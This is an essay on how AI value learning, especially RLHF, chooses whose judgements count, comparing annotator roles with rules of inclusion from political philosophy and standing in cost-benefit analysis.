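# Whose Behaviour Counts as Evidence When AI Systems Learn Values

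## How AI systems learn values from behaviour, and where people are left out

Value learning is a way of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system aims inferred from what people do, say or choose, rather than aims written out by hand. The dominant method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and a training procedure makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

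Any method that learns values from behaviour needs records of somebody's behaviour, so somebody has to choose whose to use. This choice is easy to overlook because the people in the records are mostly adults who can read a screen and answer a question. Young children, people with severe cognitive impairments, animals, the dead and people not yet born seldom or never appear in the records, although the finished systems can affect nearly all of them.

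### One comparison, from annotator to model

Before RLHF, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. It then tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and errors. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators, the people a developer recruits to compare or rate outputs, rank several outputs on a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including those nobody ranked. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they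 still need the same comparisons from the same sort of people.

Suppose a user writes that her 81-year-old father has had two minor crashes and asks what she should do. Output A tells her to take away his car keys. Output B suggests they book a driving assessment together. Of five annotators, three choose A and two choose B.

The father is unlikely to be among the five, because projects often recruit annotators who are easy to reach. For the reward-modelling project *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students did the annotating. Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators were. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which cites an analysis by Chalkidis, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

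The next step is to screen the annotators. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, as Coyne recounts, counted it against annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. Some screening is plainly necessary, since people do paste in answers they have not thought about, but it can also change the majority verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for annotators who contradicted themselves on identical or near-identical material. One had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the pool rated material about 13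 points more harmful on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a consistency filter would probably not disproportionately remove any group defined by those traits. It would still remove more of the lenient raters. Some of the link between consistency and severity could be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether filtering yields a better reward model. Their figures do show that a screening rule with no apparent connection to anyone's values can change the values in the data.

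People who provide more data can also have more influence on what a system learns. If every comparison counts equally, an annotator who completes 2,000 has a hundred times the influence of one who completes 20. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to whoever talked to it on Twitter. A vocal minority talked to it a great deal and taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

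The last step is to aggregate the judgements. If three of five annotators prefer A to B, the developer can record that A won, which erases the two dissenters, record a 60 per cent preference for A, or discard the comparison. *Omni-Reward* discarded 15 per cent of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, and a rule like that removes exactly the questions on which people differ. A method that preserves the overall proportions can still misrepresent the groups within them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) constructs a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences correctly predicts an even split overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not as behaviour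 they observed in a model. They propose requiring developers to state whose preferences define success, separately from what the model should do with those preferences.

### Three decisions nobody can hand to the machine

Baum sorts choices like these under three headings. Standing concerns whose values go into the system. Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each of those people values, and aggregation is the rule for combining the findings into one guide to action. In the example of the elderly driver, recruitment and screening implicitly decided who had standing, the comparison task measured their values, and weights and majority rule combined the results.

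None of the three has a neutral setting. On measurement, Baum points to a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, whose results ranged from minus 6 per cent a year to infinity, partly because the researchers asked in different ways. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either could be said to reflect her true view. The problem is starker with standing, because a self-driving car that learns its habits from its occupants gives no standing to the other people who have to live with its emissions. The amounts are not trivial, since one study that Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the vehicle.

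Baum argues that designers who want a system to discover society's values for itself cannot just "let the AI figure it out", because they have to specify how it would do so. A procedure for deciding who counts needs inputs from somebody, and whoever sets up the procedure has to choose those people before it runs. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

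The example is hard to fault as a demonstration that somebody must make a first choice, but it also shows that the choice can be revised. An all-male electorate was an indefensible starting group, yet it eventually voted to enlarge itself. A designer could therefore accept Baum's whole argument and still treat the first group as provisional, starting with people nobody would object to and letting them admit the rest.

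### A starting group that enlarges itself

Economists have worked out how a procedure like that behaves. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, treated group membership as a problem of collective choice, in which each person in a society has an opinion about who belongs and a rule turns those opinions into a list of members. Dimitrov, Sung and Xu (2003), in *Procedural Group Identification*, then studied procedures that start from a founding set and add anyone whom at least one current member regards as belonging, repeating this until a round adds nobody.

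The example has three people. Person 1 thinks that 1 and 2 belong in the group, person 2 thinks that 2 and 3 do, and person 3 thinks that only 2 does. If the founders are all those who include themselves, the group starts with 1 and 2. Person 2 then brings in 3, so everyone ends up in the group. If the founders are only those whom everybody includes, the group starts with person 2 alone. Person 2 again brings in 3, but neither of them includes 1, so person 1 is left out.

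The regress is not endless, because a finite society runs out of people to add. But the final group depends on the founding rule, since the same opinions produced different groups when only that rule changed. It also depends on the admission rule. If newcomers needed the approval of every current member instead of just one, the first version would stop at persons 1 and 2, because person 1 does not include person 3.

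Both procedures also have difficulty with beings who hold no opinions about who belongs to the group. They assume a society whose members have views about one another, and somebody has to choose that society. Suppose it includes one member, such as an infant or a hen, who lists nobody. Then no one is on everybody's list, so the second procedure has no founders and the final group is empty. The first procedure can still produce a group, but the silent member can never be a founder and gets in only if a member nominates it. Baum's argument therefore also applies to the choice of society. The procedure can determine who belongs to the group, but somebody must first decide whose opinions it consults.

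The dispute also arises in AI. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligent system would do what existing humans would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. The page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the wiki Arbital, defends this partly as a safeguard against the flawed values of whoever programs the system. If the ancient Greeks had programmed their own values into such a machine, they might have locked in a love of glorious death in battle. A standard for improving on those values, such as learning new facts and hearing more arguments, might have let later generations escape this. The page argues similarly that a small minority who strongly objected to hurting animals ought to be enough to prevent it, since most people would gain little from hurting them in a world run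 by a superintelligence.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret builds on Baum and doubts that we can rely on humans coming to care enough about animals. Moret compares consulting only humans to a version of CEV that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. With enough thought, men might come to weigh women's interests equally with their own, but nobody would gamble on that if they could include women from the start. Those left out count only as far as those consulted come to care about them, and Moret thinks factory farming is evidence of how far humans are likely to care about animals.

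For a decisive minority to protect animals without putting others at risk, somebody also has to choose the right bargaining rule beforehand. A rule that gives a few people this power may let a few others do great harm. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection that if negotiations start from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator, a small faction that wants others to suffer can extract enormous concessions.

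Baum's argument does not rule out a provisional group, but it does refute the idea that designers who adopt one stay neutral. The designers choose the founding members, the terms for admitting others, and how the system treats outsiders until the founders consider admitting them. A being that dies before the group is enlarged will only ever receive that interim treatment.

### Interests, evidence and authority

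Much of the trouble comes from the word "standing", which Baum defines as having one's ethical views included. That definition fits voters better than cows. Moret's quotation of it includes "or morally relevant interests" in brackets after "ethics views", which extends the question to interests as well as views. A being's interests count if the people who design or run a system give weight to how the system's conduct affects that being. Its behaviour serves as evidence if developers infer something from records of what it does. It has authority if its decision gives developers a reason to act even when they think the decision is mistaken.

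Engineers can take into account the interests of a girl who will be born in 2150. For example, how a fleet of cars uses energy now may affect the climate she lives in. But she has no behaviour to record, and she cannot decide anything. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that a system might serve her indirectly, through living people's concern for those who come after them. He adds that this concern probably fades for the more distant future, and that it would be safer to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right.

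Other combinations of evidence, interests and authority are common. A pharmacist paid by a developer to check dosages supplies evidence, but the system does not weigh her interests and her employer may overrule her. A cow has interests, and there is plenty of its behaviour to study, but it has no authority. An executive who can overturn the annotators' judgements has authority even if none of his own choices are in the data.

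Moving from one of these to another requires an argument. People's behaviour doesn't always reflect their interests, for example, because they sometimes choose things that harm them. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A system that treated their modest demands as a full account of their interests would short-change the people who already had least. Gabriel also sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences, the preferences shown by people's actions, any weight or authority over what a machine ought to do.

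The step from interests to authority has more support, since many people think that those affected by a decision should have a say in it (political philosophers call this the all-affected principle). One defence is that asking the people affected produces better results for them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) say this defence would have to show both that the better results are achievable for AI and that leaving the decision to knowledgeable people would not achieve them equally well. If the only reason to ask people is that they know their own lives best, their answers serve as evidence rather than as votes, and an accurate enough prediction of those answers would do just as well.

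### What an annotator is for

Coyne draws a similar distinction between three roles for annotators, which differ most clearly when an annotator and a designer disagree. On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so a designer who disagrees can overrule them. On the evidence model, the annotators' judgment is evidence of something beyond the designers' wishes, either a fact or the views of a community, so it would be irrational to ignore it. On the authority model, the annotators' judgment is a reason to change the system, whether or not it is evidence of anything.

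Each role brings its own test of who belongs, and Coyne follows the consequences through the rest of the process.

| Role | Who belongs in the pool | How to check the work | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; those who diverge too far leave | Against the designers' own answers, or against other annotators | Treat it as noise; a single verdict usually suffices |
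| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Against other annotators | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | By neither of those checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative draw from the population | By neither of those checks | A moral question; majority rule is one starting point |

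The question about the father's car keys would go to different people in each row. A company extending its own policy would want annotators who know that policy well. To learn which advice prevents more injuries, a developer should ask people who assess older drivers for a living, and probably some older drivers too, since people in a situation often foresee harms that outsiders miss. To learn what the public considers respectful, a developer needs only a cross-section of the public, provided it includes people in their eighties. The authority model also requires a cross-section, but the developer must agree in advance to accept the answer.

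That last condition is hard to meet. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has any authority, but a representative group might acquire some, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the designers consent. One objection is that the designers still write the questions and choose how to count the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies they do not directly control, as governments do with independent agencies. This comparison is generous to developers, because governments usually set up such agencies by law, whereas a developer's consent to its annotators' authority is, as Coyne admits, seldom explicit. A developer that can quietly drop an unwelcome answer from the training data also keeps most of its control.

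Coyne finds authority and extension inconsistent, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers, coaching them with worked examples and overruling them when they stray all destroy the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since they aim at different standards. The exception is a nested preference, where the designers want the system to follow the community's sense of what is harmful. Extending the designers' judgment then means finding out what the community thinks, so the annotators should be people who can supply that. Authority and evidence are the easiest roles to combine. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's analogy of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court selected the jurors. Still, a person told both to seek the truth and to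 represent a constituency may feel torn between the two.

Real projects often mix the roles without noticing. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", which is extension, but they also asked prospective annotators how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which looks more like a search for evidence. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators follow attributes and guidelines set in advance, and the paper lists as a limitation that this "may not fully capture minority preferences". This would not be a limitation under a pure extension model, so listing it suggests that the researchers wanted the annotators to be evidence of something wider.

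Coyne most harshly criticises developers who describe their annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public but keep control of the outcome, because responsibility for harm then appears to shift to people who never had the power to prevent it. He recommends separating annotation tasks and treating judgements as extension on matters of style, as evidence on factual accuracy and what a community finds offensive, and as authority on political controversy.

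These questions remain when a machine replaces the annotators. In constitutional AI, a language model does the ranking by applying written principles. According to Coyne, designers who write the principles are extending their own judgment, while the model's interpretation of words such as "harmful" draws on the people who wrote its pretraining text. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a body chosen to represent the public picks the principles instead, but someone still has to choose its members.

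All four pools in the table consist of people who can do the work. The 81-year-old father could join any of them if a developer sought him out, but a two-year-old could not, nor could the father after some years of advanced dementia. Their interests can still count, but only if someone else in the process, whether a designer, an annotator or a chosen proxy, takes them into account.

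## Rules of inclusion from political philosophy

Political philosophers call the question of who should take part in a collective decision the boundary problem. It comes up whenever people agree to hold a vote but disagree about who should vote. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. An old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats and still disagree about the electorate. The unionist would accept a referendum in Northern Ireland alone, or across the whole United Kingdom. The nationalist would reject both, because the border that defines those electorates is itself in dispute.

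In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that no vote could settle a dispute like this, because a vote on who may vote would first require a decision about who may take part in it, and so on without end. Seth Baum gives a similar reason for denying that designers can leave the question of standing to the machine. Each step back need not bring in more people, so the regress may never reach a point where everyone is included. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes over boundaries, and that democrats should claim less for the theory.

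Arrhenius replies that democracy can be either a decision method or an ideal about how people should share power. As a method, it does not have to determine who gets a vote, because the ideal that led people to adopt it can do that. Utilitarians, for example, would give the vote to whichever group would produce the most well-being. As an ideal, democracy does need an account of who belongs, but people can reach one through argument and evidence. They need not vote on the definition of democracy, just as no utilitarian thinks that the right definition of well-being is whichever one maximises well-being.

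This answers the charge of logical impossibility, but it is less help to anyone who has to act, because reasonable people disagree about the right account and somebody still has to pick one. Arrhenius considers a single vote on what should count as being affected, but everyone would have to take part, which he admits is impossible in practice. So an AI developer still chooses which people to include, though it can give reasons for that choice, which is more than Whelan's regress suggests.

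### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it back to Justinian's law code, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The main argument for it is that people need a say to protect their interests. For example, Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, and the whole city lay within 40 kilometres of the plant. Swedish voters controlled the decision through their parliament. The Danes had almost no say, although Arrhenius thinks they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

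Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect someone's interests for that person to have a say in it. The political philosopher David Miller argues that the "actually" version is circular. Suppose group X must choose between two policies. The first gives X 10 units of benefit and takes 10 from group Y. The second gives X 5 and leaves Y unchanged. Y is affected only if X chooses the first policy, so nobody can tell whether Y should vote until the vote is over. Arrhenius answers that the two policies should be compared with each other, not with the present. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, so Y should have a say from the start.

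That solves the circularity, but people rarely know the effects of their options in advance. If possible effects are enough, Miller thinks the electorate would have to include every human being. Robert Goodin accepts this result and, as Fung and Gray report, would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's reading the only coherent one, but objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

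Arrhenius prefers to scale people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, which would leave most people with little or no influence over most decisions. But small amounts of influence can add up. Suppose five villagers each face a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units, while a million strangers each face a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives each villager a weight of 1 and each stranger a weight of 0.00001. Together, the strangers have a weight of 10 and the villagers have 5, so the strangers would win a weighted vote. A system with hundreds of millions of users creates many cases like this.

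The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that people can have a say without having a vote. The woman can have a veto, and the suitors can try to persuade her with flowers and poems. This reply saves the principle, but leaves it settling very little until somebody specifies which effects count and how much influence each should give.

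It is also unclear why being affected should entitle anyone to a vote in particular. Bengtson (2020), in *Who Should Decide?*, considers the argument that people need a vote to govern themselves. But someone who joins a larger electorate gains a tiny share of control over many strangers' lives and gives up a large share of control over her own. Bengtson also argues that supporters cannot restrict the principle to people a decision harms. If the point is to protect interests, a rich man who would benefit from a tax cut also has a claim to vote on it.

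### Everyone a decision binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone bound by a decision or a body of rules should have a say in it. Supporters argue that a government that commands people, and punishes those who disobey, owes them a part in making its commands. They often add that the principle would keep electorates close to their present size.

This second claim is doubtful. Arrhenius points out that Swedish law would require him to wear a seat belt even if he never got into a car. In the same sense, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable to prosecution. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin adds that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks, wherever they do it. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius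 conclude that the all-subjected principle might work best as a subset of the all-affected principle.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, also doubts the argument about commands. A teacher has authority over what goes into an exam even if her pupils don't help to set the questions. It is also unclear how voting preserves the autonomy of an outvoted minority that must obey a law it thinks mistaken. Valentini accepts that taking part can express people's equal status and make them feel that a decision is theirs, but she sees these as two considerations among many.

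### Starting from the point of a vote

Valentini thinks the search for one general rule of inclusion is misguided. She separates who should decide from how they should decide and what they should choose. When a university appoints a lecturer, the candidates have more at stake than anyone, yet nobody would let them vote. Some departments let all their members decide, while others use a small committee, sometimes with outside experts. Any of these arrangements can be right, depending on which best serves teaching and research in that department. Valentini likewise sees democracy as one way of distributing power, justified only where it serves values such as equality and stability. She therefore proposes asking which values are at stake, and what is feasible, before drawing any boundary. Effects on people's interests usually still matter, but mainly as something the deciders should consider.

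Valentini tests this on her own reactions to two votes in 2016, when she was an Italian living in Britain. She expected the American presidential election to affect her more than the Brexit referendum, but being excluded from the referendum troubled her more. She thinks this was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term European Union (EU) residents vote, whereas a worldwide American election is unworkable. Britain was also changing the terms on which she had moved there. One person's feelings are weak evidence, and Valentini concedes that the second reason is disputable, because every EU country had the right to leave. Still, the example makes it plausible that the people with the most at stake do not always have the strongest claim to a vote.

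Valentini's approach works best where a practice has an agreed purpose, as a university does. People do not agree on what a general-purpose chatbot is for. A developer that followed her approach would first have to settle that dispute, which would require deciding whose opinions to consult.

Relational egalitarians think that justice requires people to relate as equals, and they use this single value to decide who belongs in the electorate. In their view, people who live under shared decisions relate as equals only if they make those decisions together, so the electorate should consist of people who are socially related. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account ...*, work out what follows from different meanings of "socially related". Two people might be related if they can communicate, or if one could treat the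 other in a way that egalitarians condemn, such as by dominating her. Either test can require the relation to run in one direction or in both.

If one-way communication is enough, future people are included, since the living can leave them a letter, but the dead are not. If one-way mistreatment is enough, the dead are included as well. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen imagine a son who carries out his late father's wish to have a book published, but ignores the same wish from his late mother because he thinks women should not write books. If the relation has to run both ways, the dead and future people are both excluded. So is a paralysed hospital patient who cannot communicate and whose nurse abuses him with racist remarks, although a theory of equality should surely give grounds for condemning the nurse.

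Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen assume that the dead should not take part in democratic decisions, so they conclude that no single idea of social relations works for both a theory of justice and an account of democracy. They suggest that the least bad solution may be to use a different idea for each. That seems right for the people whom data collection misses, who often resemble the patient. Others can wrong them even when they cannot respond, so a test for deciding who should vote is a poor test of whose treatment matters.

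### A chatbot with users everywhere

Suppose a company must decide whether its chatbot, which people use worldwide, should help farmers fit more hens into a shed. The farmers would earn more, and shoppers would pay less for eggs. The hens would suffer, and crowding might help disease spread to people who have never used the chatbot.

Under the all-affected principle, the farmers and the shoppers have a claim to a say. If possible effects count, so does anyone who might catch the disease, which could be nearly everyone. The all-subjected principle is much narrower. The chatbot does not command farmers to do anything, although it might refuse to help them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* compares such a refusal to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as customers can buy meat elsewhere. So the company's rules arguably bind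 no one if farmers can turn to a rival chatbot. If this chatbot became the only practical way to run a farm, the rules would bind the farmers, but still not the person who catches the disease. This exclusion makes the all-subjected principle hard to accept as a complete account of who should have a say.

The table extends this to other groups. Some entries are disputed. For instance, Tännsjö denies in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation ...* that anyone alive can affect people several generations away. Valentini's proposal has no column because whom it includes depends on the practice in question.

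| Group | All-affected | All-subjected | Relating as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, if they have something at stake | Disputed; perhaps not while they can switch | Yes, if they can exchange messages with others |
| Non-users | Disputed; Goodin includes anyone possibly affected, while Arrhenius scales influence to probability | Only if somebody uses the system to bind them | Yes, on the same condition |
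| Children | Yes in principle, perhaps through a proxy | Disputed; yes on a plain reading, but Valentini thinks the case of pupils counts against it | Yes, except perhaps infants |
| Animals | They have interests at stake; a proxy might represent them | Probably not, since they cannot follow commands or understand threats | No vote, but voters should consider their interests |
| The dead | Yes, according to Bengtson, if events after death can harm or legally affect them | Unclear | Only if one-way mistreatment is enough |
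| Future people | Usually yes; Tännsjö disagrees about distant generations | Sometimes, according to Bengtson | Yes on one-way readings, no on two-way readings |

Rules of inclusion that give the same result for adult users give different results for almost everyone else, so a developer that consults only its users will seldom notice which rule it has adopted.

### Votes or experts

A developer that had found the right population would still need a reason to let it decide. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum compare democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, in which people with expertise in ethics choose the constraints on an AI system. Either the population or the experts could supply the judgments for RLHF or the principles for constitutional AI, so the training method does not determine who should decide.

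Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and even about whether ethical questions have correct answers, so no one can justify imposing a set of constraints by proving that it is correct. Supporters of a democratic approach hope that giving everyone a say can provide the justification instead, and so prevent some people from illegitimately coercing others through an AI system.

Steingrüber and Baum say that this favours democracy over expertise only if its defenders can establish four claims. The claims are that an AI system's constraints can coerce its users, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not deal with the problem themselves. None of these is secure. The first depends on whether users have alternatives, which regulators could protect by preventing monopolies and keeping systems from all behaving alike. The third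 faces a version of Whelan's problem. A fair vote rests on values such as equality and freedom, which some affected people might reject, so the procedure itself needs a justification. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that somebody has to add further rules, which would lack the democratic justification.

Groups of experts can also have some of democracy's supposed advantages. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But the majority in a group of 11 experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time does slightly better, at about 99 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer,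 which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic case.

Experts might instead justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as one that the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. Suppose the experts give a 60 per cent probability to a theory on which only humans matter and 40 per cent to one on which hens matter too. Helping the farmer scores 2 on the first theory and minus 10 on the second, while refusing scores 0 on both. The expected score for helping is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10, or minus 2.8. The chatbot should therefore refuse, even though the more probable theory favours helping.

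This gives the experts a reason that does not depend on a vote, but they still have to choose a population. The rule uses moral disagreement to set the probabilities, so somebody has to decide whose disagreement counts. A panel drawn from one philosophical tradition might give the hens 5 per cent instead of 40, and the chatbot would then help the farmer. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the best solution, at least for some uses, may combine expert judgment with targeted public input and safeguards against monopoly. They do not say which questions should go to experts and which to the public.

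### Choosing the population to get the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer acts in good faith. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) considers what happens when the developer does not. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the manipulator prefers. This definition includes teaching ethics, so manipulation is not always bad.

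Several rules about who has standing are defensible, so a developer can manipulate the result by arguing for the one most likely to give the answer it wants. Suppose 70 per cent of the farmers who use the chatbot want help with crowding their hens, and 70 per cent of everyone else opposes it. A company that sells to farms could limit the vote to users, arguing that its rules bind nobody else. A company that wanted its chatbot to refuse such requests could invoke the all-affected principle instead. Both could cite respectable philosophers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether either had chosen its rule sincerely. It would help to decide whose answers count before anyone sees them, unless the developer could guess what the answers would be.

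People can also manipulate a population after the developer has fixed the rule. Baum imagines a country that builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of all living humans, and a rival that kills everyone in that country so that the system follows the rival's values. If AI systems had standing, someone could also copy one many times and outvote everybody else. Baum says few AI systems combine a society's values, and those are mainly research projects, so his evidence comes from human politics, including gerrymandering and voter suppression. He also argues that past killing already biases any count of the living. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity, and their values would count for more. He says those values tend to give more weight to non-humans and future generations.

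Baum concludes that developers need a standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones, and that they cannot get it from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values. If a system counts only living adults, killing some of them does not break its rule about who has standing, because the dead have none. An objection to the killing must come from another source, such as the law or an ethical theory that does not depend on who is still alive to be counted.

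## Rules of inclusion from welfare economics

Governments decide whose losses count when they consider building a dam or an airport. Many use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on every gain and loss from a project and adds them up. The values come from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a change, or willingness to accept, the least they would take to put up with one. Suppose travellers would pay £10 million for a new airport and its neighbours would accept £8 million for the noise. The travellers could compensate the neighbours in full and still be £2 million better off, so the airport passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, even if the neighbours receive nothing.

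Economists like the test because it doesn't require comparing one person's pleasure with another's misery. But the result depends on whose sums the analyst includes. A baby who sleeps under the flight path and the bats in the trees where the runway will go have no money. If the planes also pass over a town across the border, its residents have money, but the analyst may never ask them.

### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

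*The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) named this problem "standing", after the standing a person needs to bring a case to court. It lists four ways to give someone standing. The person can take part in the decision, the analyst can count their preferences if these are meaningful, the analyst can count their welfare if they cannot express meaningful preferences, or someone they did not choose can represent them.

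At the airport, a neighbour might sit on the planning committee or only answer a survey about noise. An analyst could count the baby's lost sleep, or a children's commissioner could speak for the baby. Most annotators in RLHF have standing only through their preferences, since they do not help decide what the system is for. A baby can have standing only through welfare or a representative, and these may give different results. The analyst needs evidence about babies, whereas the commissioner has a vote even if mistaken about the baby's interests.

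Trumbull (1990) replied in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, where he tried to settle particular cases from the method's value assumptions. He argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful only as far as people generally accept those assumptions, so analysts can use their implications to decide whose preferences to count. Part of the argument that followed was about borders. By Dobes's account in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Whittington and MacRae asked how far beyond a border the analyst should keep counting, and Trumbull answered that nothing about a border implies that anyone must ignore effects on the other side.

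The usual reason for counting only benefits within a country's border is that a project's benefits should count only when they go to the people who pay for it through their taxes. Taken literally, this rule would exclude babies, since they pay no taxes. An AI company that consulted only its paying subscribers would apply the same rule. Trumbull's appeal to consensus raises the boundary problem again, because somebody has to choose whose agreement matters.

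Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, divided the problem of standing into "where", "who" and "what". For a chatbot, "where" would be the countries whose people the developer considers, "who" would be the people in those countries who count, such as undocumented residents, and "what" would be which of their preferences count. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, adds the time period, which for harms in the distant future also brings in the rate at which analysts discount them.

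Boardman and colleagues complain that most government agencies give vague guidance on standing, or whose benefits and costs count, and the practices Dobes describes are loose. One textbook lets the decision-maker name the group whose benefits count. Dobes objects that a study confined to the poor or the elderly could count a project's benefits but leave out the taxpayers who fund it. Analysts in New South Wales reportedly give people without standing a weight of 40 per cent, which Dobes considers arbitrary.

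*Comment* (Zerbe, 1991) takes a stricter approach, treating standing as a matter of legal rights. Where the rights are unclear, Zerbe would calculate a separate total for each reading of them. Dobes thinks a decision-maker with two totals would be no better able to choose between them. That seems too harsh, because comparing the totals would show whether the dispute about standing affects the decision. If both totals favour the project, for example, the dispute does not matter. A developer could run the same check by training one reward model on users' comparisons and another on comparisons from the wider public.

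### Excluding preferences without excluding people

*A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Zerbe, 2023) gives stolen goods a value of zero to the thief, unless the analysis concerns whether the law against theft is itself a good one. The thief still has standing, so his willingness to pay for a planned government hospital counts like anyone else's.

This works fairly well within one country, but a chatbot has users in many. Some countries treat sex between men as a crime, so a filter based on local law could discard much of what gay men there want from the system, at least until someone reconsidered whether the law was just.

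The economist John Harsanyi proposed a filter that does not depend on the law. He defended a utilitarianism based on people's preferences, but he would exclude preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians' obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, Harsanyi wrote, "but not with his whole personality". Goodin (2010) observes in *Laundering preferences* that without some such filter, utilitarians cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving man from the benefit of indulging his sadism.

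Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at a colleague's promotion party. Output A teases him about his parking and output B brings up his divorce. Of 100 annotators, 55 choose A and 45 choose B. If 10 of the 45 chose B because they enjoy watching people squirm, Harsanyi's rule would delete those 10 comparisons and keep the 35 from people who found B funnier. A's share would rise from 55 to 61 per cent. The 10 annotators' judgements about recipes and tax forms would stay in the data.

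A comparison records which joke somebody chose, but not why. A developer would have to ask, and a spiteful annotator could say that joke B was funnier. Resentment is even harder to classify, because a tenant may justifiably resent a landlord who cheated her. Harsanyi thought that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he left developing one for another occasion.

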